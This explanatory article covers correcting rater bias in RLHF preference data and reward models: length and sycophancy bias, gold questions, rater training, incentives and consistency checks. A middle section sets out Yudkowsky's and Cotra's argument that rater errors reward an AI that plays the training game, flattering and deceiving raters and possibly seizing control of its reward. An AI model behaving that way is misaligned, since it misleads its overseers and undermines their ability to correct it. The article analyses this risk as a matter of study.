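# Correcting known rater biases in preference data and reward models

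## What is rater bias, and why does correcting it matter?

Rater bias is systematic error in the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and record which one is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and train language models to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. Some of the raters' mistakes consistently favour longer answers, more confident answers, or answers that agree with the person asking, and a model trained on those judgements learns the same biases.

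Developers and researchers try to correct rater bias by choosing and training raters more carefully, giving them written critiques of the answers, and adjusting the software that learns from their choices. One reason is everyday quality, since users gain nothing from padding and flattery. Another is the AI safety argument that biased ratings favour systems that seek approval over systems that care about what the raters value. That argument depends on exactly how ratings shape behaviour.

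### From judgements to behaviour

Developers rely on preference data (records of which of two answers a rater judged better) because they cannot specify what a good answer is, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the method. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A rater typically sees two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers often reduce this mark to a single bit that records which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and sometimes both are wrong.

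Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these records into behaviour in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

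If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Fitting works backwards from choices to scores. If raters preferred A in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes how developers adjust the reward model to maximise the average log-probability of the raters' choices. This objective measures only agreement with the raters, so it reflects quality only to the extent that they recognised it.

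In the second step developers train the policy, the language model that will talk to users, to produce answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a weight β. For an ideally trained policy the outcome has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as the starting point of their analysis (they write β for the inverse of the weight here):

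new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A small β therefore means strong pressure towards high scores. Developers can also skip the second round of training and use best-of-N, which draws N answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The pressure towards high scores then grows with N.

### Errors that average out and errors that training learns

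Raters often disagree. Shen and colleagues cite earlier projects that reported agreement of 76% on summaries and 73% on answers to general instructions. Disagreement on that scale does less damage than one might expect, as long as the errors behind it are random.

Suppose careful raters would prefer A in 80% of comparisons, but inattention flips 30% of the recorded choices at random. A then wins 62% of the recorded comparisons. The difference in fitted scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A stays ahead, as it would at any flip rate below one half. Shen and colleagues found this pattern when they flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, so the predictions became less confident but did not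 reverse.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a harsher test, which replaced labels on a graded preference scale with random ones. On RewardBench, a benchmark that counts how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score, accuracy fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 when a quarter of them were random and 0.757 when half were. It dropped to 0.532, close to guessing, only when all the labels were random. Accuracy hardly fell in another condition, called "systematic shift", but there each label moved one step up or down with equal chance. Because these errors had no preferred direction, they were still random in the sense that matters here, and the result doesn't show that reward models can tolerate bias.

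A systematic error goes in the same direction across many cases, so more data does not cancel it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace one hypothetical case through the whole process. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose two answers are equally good, only one offers this validation, and unaffected raters split evenly between them. If strained raters make a fifth of the judgements and choose the validating answer 65% of the time, it wins 53% of comparisons in the pooled data. A reward model that fits the data exactly then scores it 0.12 higher than the other answer.

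Even a gap as small as 0.12 matters, because the policy step divides it by β. At β = 0.1, the odds of the validating answer rise by a factor of exp(1.2), about 3.3. A policy that chose between only these two answers, and used to give them equally often, would now give the validating one 77% of the time, or 92% at β = 0.05. The strain effect is a conjecture, and its numbers are illustrative and have yet to be measured, but the arithmetic applies to any bias of the same size.

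Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but not rater bias. Over 100 comparisons, chance alone moves the winning share by about 5 percentage points, which is enough to hide a 3-point bias. Over 10,000 comparisons, chance moves it by only half a point, so the bias is clear in the data and a reward model learns it more precisely.

Hiring more raters also helps less when their judgements are correlated. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1. Together they provide about as much independent information as 48 unconnected raters. The 0.1 is assumed, since nobody has measured the real correlation. Raters who share an error also agree with one another, so quality control based on disagreement misses the error.

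The usual test of a reward model does not expose rater bias. Developers set aside some of the preference data and count how often the model predicts the rater's choice. If the same raters supplied the test data, a model that has learned their bias scores better because of it. To find the error, developers need a source of correct answers that does not share the bias, such as a proof checker or a verified fact. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute a systematic tilt in rewards based on preference data to the raters, whereas if aரeward from a proof checker or a program's own tests favours bad answers, somebody specified the check wrongly.

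### The known biases

Most known biases involve a spurious feature, a trait of an answer that predicts its score without making the answer better. The most familiar is length. Longer answers look more helpful, an error that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as verbosity bias. It also lists confidence bias, where raters prefer a wrong answer that reads fluently. Headings and bullet points can sway raters too, by making an answer look more organised than its content is. Raters can also mistake jargon for expertise. To test for this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used rewriting instructions that replace an answer's technical terms with plain words. It treated vagueness in a similar way, contrasting a broad survey of many points with a closer treatment of one.

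Agreement with the user is a different sort of trait because it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief against the facts or sound judgement. Lambert traces it to human failings that raters' written criteria often leave out. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy. He also mentions prefix bias, which gives too much weight to the opening of an answer.

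Unlike other rater biases, order bias doesn't depend on the answer itself. Some raters favour whichever answer they read first, or last. Developers can turn this bias into random error by shuffling the order at random. Shuffling doesn't correct a bias towards length, because an answer is just as long wherever it appears on the screen.

Some disagreements between raters involve no error. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, one user wants detail that another finds tiresome, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical question may annoy people in casual conversation. Correcting a bias therefore requires first deciding which preferences are mistakes.

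### Where a bias enters and where it grows

The rater's judgement is the first of three points at which a bias can enter or grow. Instructions, fatigue, expertise and screen design all affect what a rater picks. Having the same person write a prompt and judge the answers may also affect the choice, because a sycophantic answer flatters the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert reports that whether to do this is an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman. Developers can address bias at this point by selecting, training and testing raters, checking whether a rater's judgements are consistent, supplying model-written critiques that point out errors the rater may have missed, and using fact-checking and expert raters.

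The second point is how the reward model generalises. Raters judge a limited set of answers, and the reward model has to score all the others. Its scores can depend on anything that predicted the raters' choices in the training data, including traits that merely accompanied good answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models as prone to memorising erroneous patterns in preference data, and notes that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. A reward model can therefore be more biased than its raters, and later evidence indicates that this happens. Methods at this stage rebalance the preference data, change how the reward model learns from it, or remove the part of the finished score that length or some other spurious feature explains.

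Optimising the policy can then amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one, according to an analysis by Shapira and colleagues. They prove that a trait becomes more common after training exactly when it correlates positively with exp(score / β) among the starting policy's own answers. Under weak optimisation pressure, this condition simplifies, and the trait spreads if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with an answer's rank among the candidates in place of its score.

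The growth of a trait such as sycophancy scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the trait, so training has little to amplify in a policy that almost never agrees with false claims. When optimization pressure is strong, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the exponential weighting, so sycophancy can grow even if sycophantic answers score lower on average than corrections.

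Strong optimisation also moves the policy towards answers unlike any that the raters judged, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments that used a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The trained reward model's score kept rising after the gold model's score had begun to fall. At this third point, developers can raise β, draw fewer candidates in best-of-N, or subtract a penalty from the reward for the unwanted trait. Each of these limits what the policy gains from the bias but does not correct the error in the preference data.

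### Why rater error favours an approval-seeker

The safety argument compares two imaginary AI systems, one that seeks the raters' approval and one that cares about what the raters value and gives the answer that serves them best. Suppose training consists of 1,000 prompts, with one point for each answer that raters judge best, and the raters misjudge the answers to 50 of them. The caring system scores 950 points, and the approval-seeker scores 1,000 if it can predict the mistakes. The two give the same answers on the 950 prompts where the raters are right, so the difference between them, the approval-care gap, is visible only on the other 50, where training rewards the approval-seeker more.

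A system can learn to anticipate raters' errors only if those errors follow a pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that they do in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictive account of what raters will reward therefore has to include their errors. A system that learned human feedback accurately would misrepresent human preferences, because it would correctly predict high ratings for answers that fool people. Yudkowsky attributes the problem to the environment, meaning the people who give the ratings, and not to any particular learning algorithm.

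More generally, he argues that a high reward doesn't prove an AI did what people wanted, because the AI could also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who assign it. He goes so far as to conclude that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards assigned by its human operators would kill them.

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, examines how such errors would affect a capable system in training. In her scenario, a company uses human feedback on a wide range of tasks to train a model, "Alex", until it can do scientific research on its own. She assumes for the sake of discussion, without claiming it is true, that the company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures. From this she infers that Alex would come to understand its own training, including the psychology and blind spots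 of its raters.

Such a system would have many chances to increase its reward through deceit. When raters hold a false belief and Alex knows better, agreeing with them gets more reward than correcting them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would do better not to mention heliocentrism. More subtly, Alex could seem more hardworking or more ethical than it is, or make a supply chain visibly more efficient day to day while making it less resilient to rare shortages, which raters underweight. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", which means making behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people in charge and knowingly departing from their intent whenever that raises the reward.

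She considers obvious remedies such as slower, more thoughtful raters, written justifications from the model, and penalties for detected bad behaviour. She expects these to remove most everyday faults but not the incentive, because Alex's best strategy would then be to manipulate the better raters. In the example above, cutting the misjudged prompts from 50 to 10 narrows the caring system's deficit from 50 points to 10, but the approval-seeker still scores higher.

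Cotra grants that Alex would pose no imminent danger in the laboratory if it flattered people the way they often flatter teachers and employers. She worries about how the strategy that training has reinforced would carry over once many copies of Alex act in the world with less supervision. At that stage, she argues, the surest way to get a high reward could be to seize control of the reward.

According to Cotra, honesty could earn as much reward as playing the training game only if the training data contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty or manipulation would earn more. Even then, the two strategies would earn the same reward, so reward alone would not favour honesty. Some people she has spoken to think training would favour it anyway, as the simpler or more natural strategy. Cotra does not find their arguments convincing and suspects that the training game would still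 be more likely, though she does not defend that claim in her essay.

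## Does choosing, training and testing raters reduce bias?

Cotra expected better raters to shrink the reward for deceit without removing it. To get better raters, developers borrow methods from other work that depends on human judgement. They screen applicants, give them written guidelines and practice with feedback, and then hide gold questions, which have known answers, among the real ones. Some also tie pay to the results. Each step pulls raters towards a standard that somebody has set. That can reduce carelessness and confusion, but it reduces a bias the raters share only if the standard doesn't have the same bias.

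### Screening and written guidelines

Employers can screen raters by subject knowledge, language or an entrance test. Published accounts tend to describe what developers did without testing whether it helped. For example, *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Polish language models and its 100,000 preference records, and describes how raters were recruited and trained.

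*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a typical entrance test. Participants were to grade ten models' answers to 62 questions on a five-point scale. They first worked through five practice questions with sample answers, discussed them as a group, and had to reach 80% agreement with expert ratings before they could start. A test this short only roughly separates accurate raters from inaccurate ones. If each practice question supplies one rating and the pass mark is four out of five, a rater who agrees with the experts 60% of the time in the long run passes about one time in three, and a rater who agrees 90% of the time fails about one time in twelve. Passing also shows only that a rater grades as the experts do, which is easier for someone who shares their biases.

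*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from preference data curated jointly by people and AI systems, measured the effect of giving raters guidelines and other information. The same raters judged three comparable batches. For the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had written guidelines on which qualities to weigh and a model-written profile of each comparison, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and which qualities a good answer needed. For the third, they could also use search engines and leading language models. The project then further trained a copy of the same reward model on each batch. The second batch raised the model's test score by 1.1 points, more than the first did, and the third raised it by 3.2.

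The 1.1-point gain is modest, since reward models trained separately on the three batches beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. The larger gain came with tools for looking things up, so it may be due more to better knowledge than to better guidance. Neither figure separates a reduction in bias from a reduction in random error.

Even with guidelines, raters also have to work out what "clear" or "complete" looks like in a real answer. Specialist search-dog handlers had the same difficulty with written benchmarks for rating search performance. According to *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, the list alone was not enough for some handlers, who might have needed to discuss and see examples of each level.

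### Practice against a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training supplies those examples. A trainer explains each quality to be rated and what counts as strong or weak on it. The raters then judge a sample performance, compare their ratings with those of experts, and discuss the differences. Organisational psychologists developed the method for appraising employees, and two meta-analyses have combined their tests of it.

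*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early studies and found that the training made ratings more accurate by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies and found a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) report both figures in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters on the earlier estimate and 69% on the later one. The later estimate is the safer guide because it draws on far more studies.

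The gain depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in how accurately raters judged which behaviours had occurred, and in differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater's ordering of people on each quality matches the experts'. The second result is mildly encouraging for preference data, because preference raters also rank things, though only two at a time.

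A more direct approach is to warn raters about their biases, which psychologists call rater error training, but it has a worse record. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite studies in which the training reduced the biases it described, but also evidence that this reduction can make ratings less accurate. This might happen with length if a rater who has learned to distrust long answers starts marking down those that needed to be long. Such an overcorrection would discard real information about quality along with the bias.

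In their own trial with 85 students, Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared error training, observation training, a course on the qualities being rated and the shared standard for rating them, all three combined, and no training. Students who took error training knew more about biases afterwards. The combined group's ratings of an employee's assigned tasks were closer to the experts' ratings than any other group's. The combined course did not improve the students' ratings of helpfulness towards colleagues, but it did improve those ratings in a second study with 42 employees. Each student group had only 15 to 19 members, so these differences are tentative.

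Practice may matter more than instruction. *Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts of training separately, using a stricter control group than earlier work had. Repeated practice ratings raised accuracy, and feedback on them raised it further. Instruction made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group. In preference data, more agreement without more accuracy could be harmful, because shared errors don't average out.

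It is uncertain how much of this applies to judging AI answers. Someone appraising an employee on video can see the relevant behaviour, but a rater comparing two medical answers may need to know which dose is correct, and can share the standard for a good answer without knowing that. Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. In medical education, *Workplace-based assessment* says rater training often has disappointing results. It suggests that courses teach raters to fill in standard forms but ignore the ideas of good performance that raters already have, and it recommends frame-of-reference training as the remedy. A gain of half a standard deviation is therefore an optimistic guess for preference raters. Training probably reduces errors about what to value, such as mistaking padding for thoroughness, more than it reduces errors of fact.

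Controlled tests of training for preference raters are hard to find. The closest is an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), whose participants compared routes through a simple grid world, not AI answers. One group learned to prefer the route that collected more reward, another learned to prefer the route that came closer to the best possible choices, and a control group learned neither rule. The researchers measured how closely each group's choices followed the rules. The experiment offers evidence on whether people can learn a prescribed way of choosing, but it can't show whether training stops them preferring long or flattering answers. Google DeepMind's study of AI help for raters also reports an accuracy gain among practised raters.

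Evaluators of AI systems use lighter versions of the method. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters separately scored the same five voice-assistant conversations on eight qualities. They then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the scoring guide before scoring 209 sessions. All three attended the meeting, so the study has no untrained group to compare them with.

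### What gold questions catch

Gold questions check raters' work after training ends. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and looks like all the other questions. If careful people split evenly over a question, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they were careful. Raters who can recognise the gold questions can be careful on those alone.

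To test the second point, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons with clear answers. Others gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option, which is a common attention check in surveys. For each type, the researchers took the raters who answered every gold question correctly and those who missed at least one, and compared their accuracy on the rest of the work. The gap was wider for the ordinary comparisons, so these are better for finding raters who do poor work.

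A rater whose work is poor and biased can still pass. Suppose an employer uses 50 gold questions with a pass mark of 80%, and the longer answer is correct in 40 of them. A rater who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, scores 80% and passes. The table compares this rater with three others and shows what each would score if the longer answer were correct in only half of the questions.

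| Rater | Correct where longer is right (of 40) | Correct where shorter is right (of 10) | Total | Total on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 40 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Reads carefully 60% of the time, otherwise guesses | 32 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Recognises the right answer 70% of the time, otherwise picks the longer | 40 | 7 | 94% | 85% |
| Right 90% of the time, whatever the length | 36 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

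On the original test, the partly biased rater in the third row looks better than the unbiased one in the fourth. The bias shows only on the ten questions where the shorter answer is correct, and ten are too few to measure it well. A rater whose true accuracy on such questions is 70% gets nine or more of the ten right about 15% of the time. An employer who wants to detect a length bias therefore needs many gold questions where the shorter answer is correct, and should score them separately. A test with only such questions would also fail, because a rater who always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

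Each of the other biases needs its own opposing questions. For sycophancy, some prompts must contain a false belief that one answer endorses and the better answer corrects. Employers can write these questions only for biases they already suspect, and only where they know the right answer. The need for a known answer limits the test because errors in preference data cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, which make poor gold questions.

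### Who writes the gold answers

Experts can write gold answers, but finding clear cases by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues automate the search by using an existing reward model to predict how likely raters are to prefer each answer, then selecting the comparisons where the prediction is furthest from 50%. They tested this with one reward model on six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model's predictions matched the human choices in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the most certain predictions. They take this as evidence that the selected comparisons are clear and that the model recovers the true preferences.

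The check relies on human choices, however, and the model may have learned the same biases that influenced those choices. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to whichever answer is longer, and one answer is better by 1.5 points on its merits. If the better answer is also longer, the scores differ by 2.5 and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 92% preference for it. If the better answer is shorter, the scores differ by only 0.5 and the predicted preference is 62%. A method that picks the most certain comparisons would choose the first kind and miss the second, which exposes the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the selected questions afterwards, but filtering can't restore useful questions that the model never selected.

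Experts have biases too. If the experts who wrote the answers to the 50 questions also favour length and mark the longer answer as correct every time, the rater who always picks the longer answer would score 100%. The rater who is right 90% of the time would score 37 out of 50, or 74%, and fail. An employer who dismisses raters below the pass mark would keep the biased rater and lose the accurate one, so the quality control would make the preference data more biased. Gold answers avoid this problem when they come from an independent standard, such as a calculation or a verified fact. Much of what preference raters judge, including tone, relevance and how much detail a person needs, has no such standard.

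### Paying for results

Gold questions give raters a reason to take care only if their answers have consequences for them. Liu and colleagues model this as a principal-agent problem. The employer first offers a contract with a base payment and a bonus if the rater's performance on n gold questions passes a test. The rater then chooses how much effort to make. The employer can't see that effort, so it has to estimate it from the rater's answers.

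In one version of the model, effort is the fraction θ of comparisons that the rater judges carefully, and the rater flips a coin for the rest. On gold questions that a careful rater always gets right, the expected score is (1 + θ)/2, so a score of 80% implies θ = 0.6. The rater weighs the expected pay against the effort, and the employer weighs the value of good data against the wage bill.

Adding gold questions makes a rater's bonus less uncertain, but only slowly, because raters adjust their effort. If a rater's effort stayed safely above the pass mark, the chance of an unlucky failure would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But a rater who knows that a pass is almost certain can ease off and still collect the bonus, so effort drifts down towards the pass mark, where luck matters again. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best pass-or-fail contract that still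 induces the desired effort, uncertainty about the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The employer's loss, compared with being able to see and set effort directly, shrinks at least that fast. The proof assumes that raters dislike risk and find each extra bit of effort harder than the last. If they did not dislike risk, a single gold question would be enough.

A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves that paying raters linearly in measured quality works better than a pass-or-fail bonus. Under linear pay, the employer's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of gold questions, and no other form of contract improves on that rate. Ignoring constants, going from 50 gold questions to 500 cuts the loss to about a quarter under a pass-or-fail bonus and to a tenth under linear pay. This ranking depends on effort varying continuously.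 Earlier work found pass-or-fail bonuses best when raters can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. The companion paper also analyses checks of raters' self-consistency as an alternative to expert checks.

These theorems are about effort, and the evidence from real raters is much narrower. The Prolific experiment compared two kinds of gold question rather than two ways of paying people, and the paper reporting it says only that good raters could "potentially" respond to incentives with better work. The theorems also don't account for bias, because the model assumes that a rater who isn't careful answers at random. An employer who used the formula above would conclude from the always-longer rater's 80% that this rater works carefully 60% of the time.

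Incentives could make length bias worse, because choosing the longer answer takes much less effort than reading carefully. If the longer answer is correct on 80% of gold questions, a bonus for scoring 80% gives a rater who has noticed the pattern a good reason to stop reading. Linear pay would still give that rater four-fifths of the maximum bonus. Balancing the gold questions for length would remove the reward for this shortcut, which is a reason to fix the questions before increasing the incentives.

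### When the raters are users

Some preference data comes from people who aren't trained or paid to rate answers. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that platforms can't insert gold questions into this kind of data, because users write their own prompts. Users know best what they were asking for, but they may also be more tempted by flattering answers when the prompt is their own.

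Cai and Li instead take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and watch how often each user prefers the stronger one. If careful raters would prefer it in a share μ of comparisons, a user with attentiveness η between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their record of choices, and the developer discards data from inattentive users. Cai and Li report that training on the filtered data improved the resulting models. The algorithm must be given μ, the probability that a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 would both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li propose that engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons to find μ, so this method also relies on experts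 to set the standard.

A user with a length bias can pass this filter, just as a paid rater can pass a badly balanced test. Suppose μ is 0.7 and the stronger model writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons. A user who always picks the longer answer chooses the stronger model 80% of the time, more often than a perfectly attentive user would, and the filter keeps all of that user's choices.

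## What can consistency checks find, and what do they miss?

Gold questions work only where somebody knows the right answer. Consistency checks don't need one, because they compare judgements with each other. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, cited in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), distinguished three kinds of reliability: stability (raters repeat their own judgements), reproducibility (other raters reach the same judgements) and accuracy (the judgements match a correct standard). Consistency checks measure stability and reproducibility, which developers hope indicate accuracy.

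### Asking the same rater again

The simplest check is to repeat a question after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, the rate was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons where the first preference was strong.

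*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items in between so that raters can't simply remember their earlier choice. The paper estimates that this adds about 5% to a project's cost. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who guesses, but a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 70% or 90%.

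Asking raters for their reasons is a poor substitute for consistency checks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

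Unstable judgements add random error to the labels, and that error can end up as a bias in the reward. Wu reversed half the labels in a public preference dataset, which left them with no information, and trained a reward model on the result. With nothing better to learn from, the model relied more on length. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels.

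### Swapping the order and looking for cycles

An order swap shows a rater the same two answers with their positions exchanged. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a version for human raters, who judged 15 pairs of answers and then the same pairs with the positions swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) applied the check to language models acting as judges, which kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first position in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second position in both orders 4.2% of the time. A judge that changed its verdicts at random would do each about equally often, so the gap indicates a bias towards the first answer.

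Another check looks for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) calls this a cyclic triad. No set of scores can reproduce it, because r(A) would have to be higher than itself. Two of the eight possible sets of choices among three answers are cycles, so a rater who guesses produces one 25% of the time. Raters don't have to answer the same question twice, which avoids the memory problem, but the check works only for comparisons, not for ratings of single answers.

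A cycle can come from sensible judgements rather than a mistake. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built such cycles by comparing each pair of answers on a different quality, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. Pooling raters' judgements can also create cycles. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in language models' choices.

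### Agreement and shared error

Developers can also give the same comparison to several raters. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not.

Raters can disagree with one another even when each is consistent over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Agreement on similarity of meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When the same raters later saw pairs again in reverse order, every score was within one point of the original. Ghafouri and colleagues describe how this can happen when one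 rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so both pass a repeat test.

High agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose three raters each independently prefer a flattering wrong answer with probability 0.8. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, because both choose it (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both reject it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The majority is wrong 89.6% of the time, because all three choose it (0.512) or exactly two do (0.384). If each rater instead preferred the correct answer with probability 0.8, any two would still agree 68% of the time, but the majority would be right 89.6% of the time, so you can't distinguish the two groups by their agreement rate. Adding raters of the first kind makes a wrong majority more likely. With nine, the majority is wrong 98% of the time.

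Repeating the questions doesn't distinguish the two groups either. If raters choose afresh each time with the same probabilities as before, both groups match their earlier choices 68% of the time, which happens to be the rate in the three-day experiment.

The table shows how four idealised raters would do on each check, assuming that one answer in every comparison is better than the other and that developers shuffle the answer order except when repeating a question.

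| Rater | Same choice on repeat | Same choice after order swap | Cycles among three answers | Agreement with a rater of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer shown | 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A rater who always picks the longer answer gets the same perfect results on consistency checks as one who is always right. Swapping the order of the answers exposes a position bias, even one that every rater shares, because the swap changes only position. Developers usually can't change an answer's length alone, because shortening it also changes its content.

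### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, also from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were chosen to be borderline.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in their main results, but 54.9% of about 43,900 pairs were inconsistent in a robustness check with the same cut-offs. The true rate for PRISM is therefore unclear.

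Some of the PluriHarms gaps were reasonable, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across all raters, the reworded version averaged 14.9 points lower, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction as well as making them more scattered.

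The researchers also classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", ratings that don't reflect a real opinion. One person, for example, rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They judged another 14 to be "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers attributed four other cases to confusion or inattention and the last to a real but unsettled view.

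The filtering analysis used a different measure. It grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A low ratio counted as consistent.

They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13.19 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of raters, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one moves the overall mean by half the gap, about 6.6 points. To classify prompts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared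 with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 changes come from filtering out inconsistent raters.

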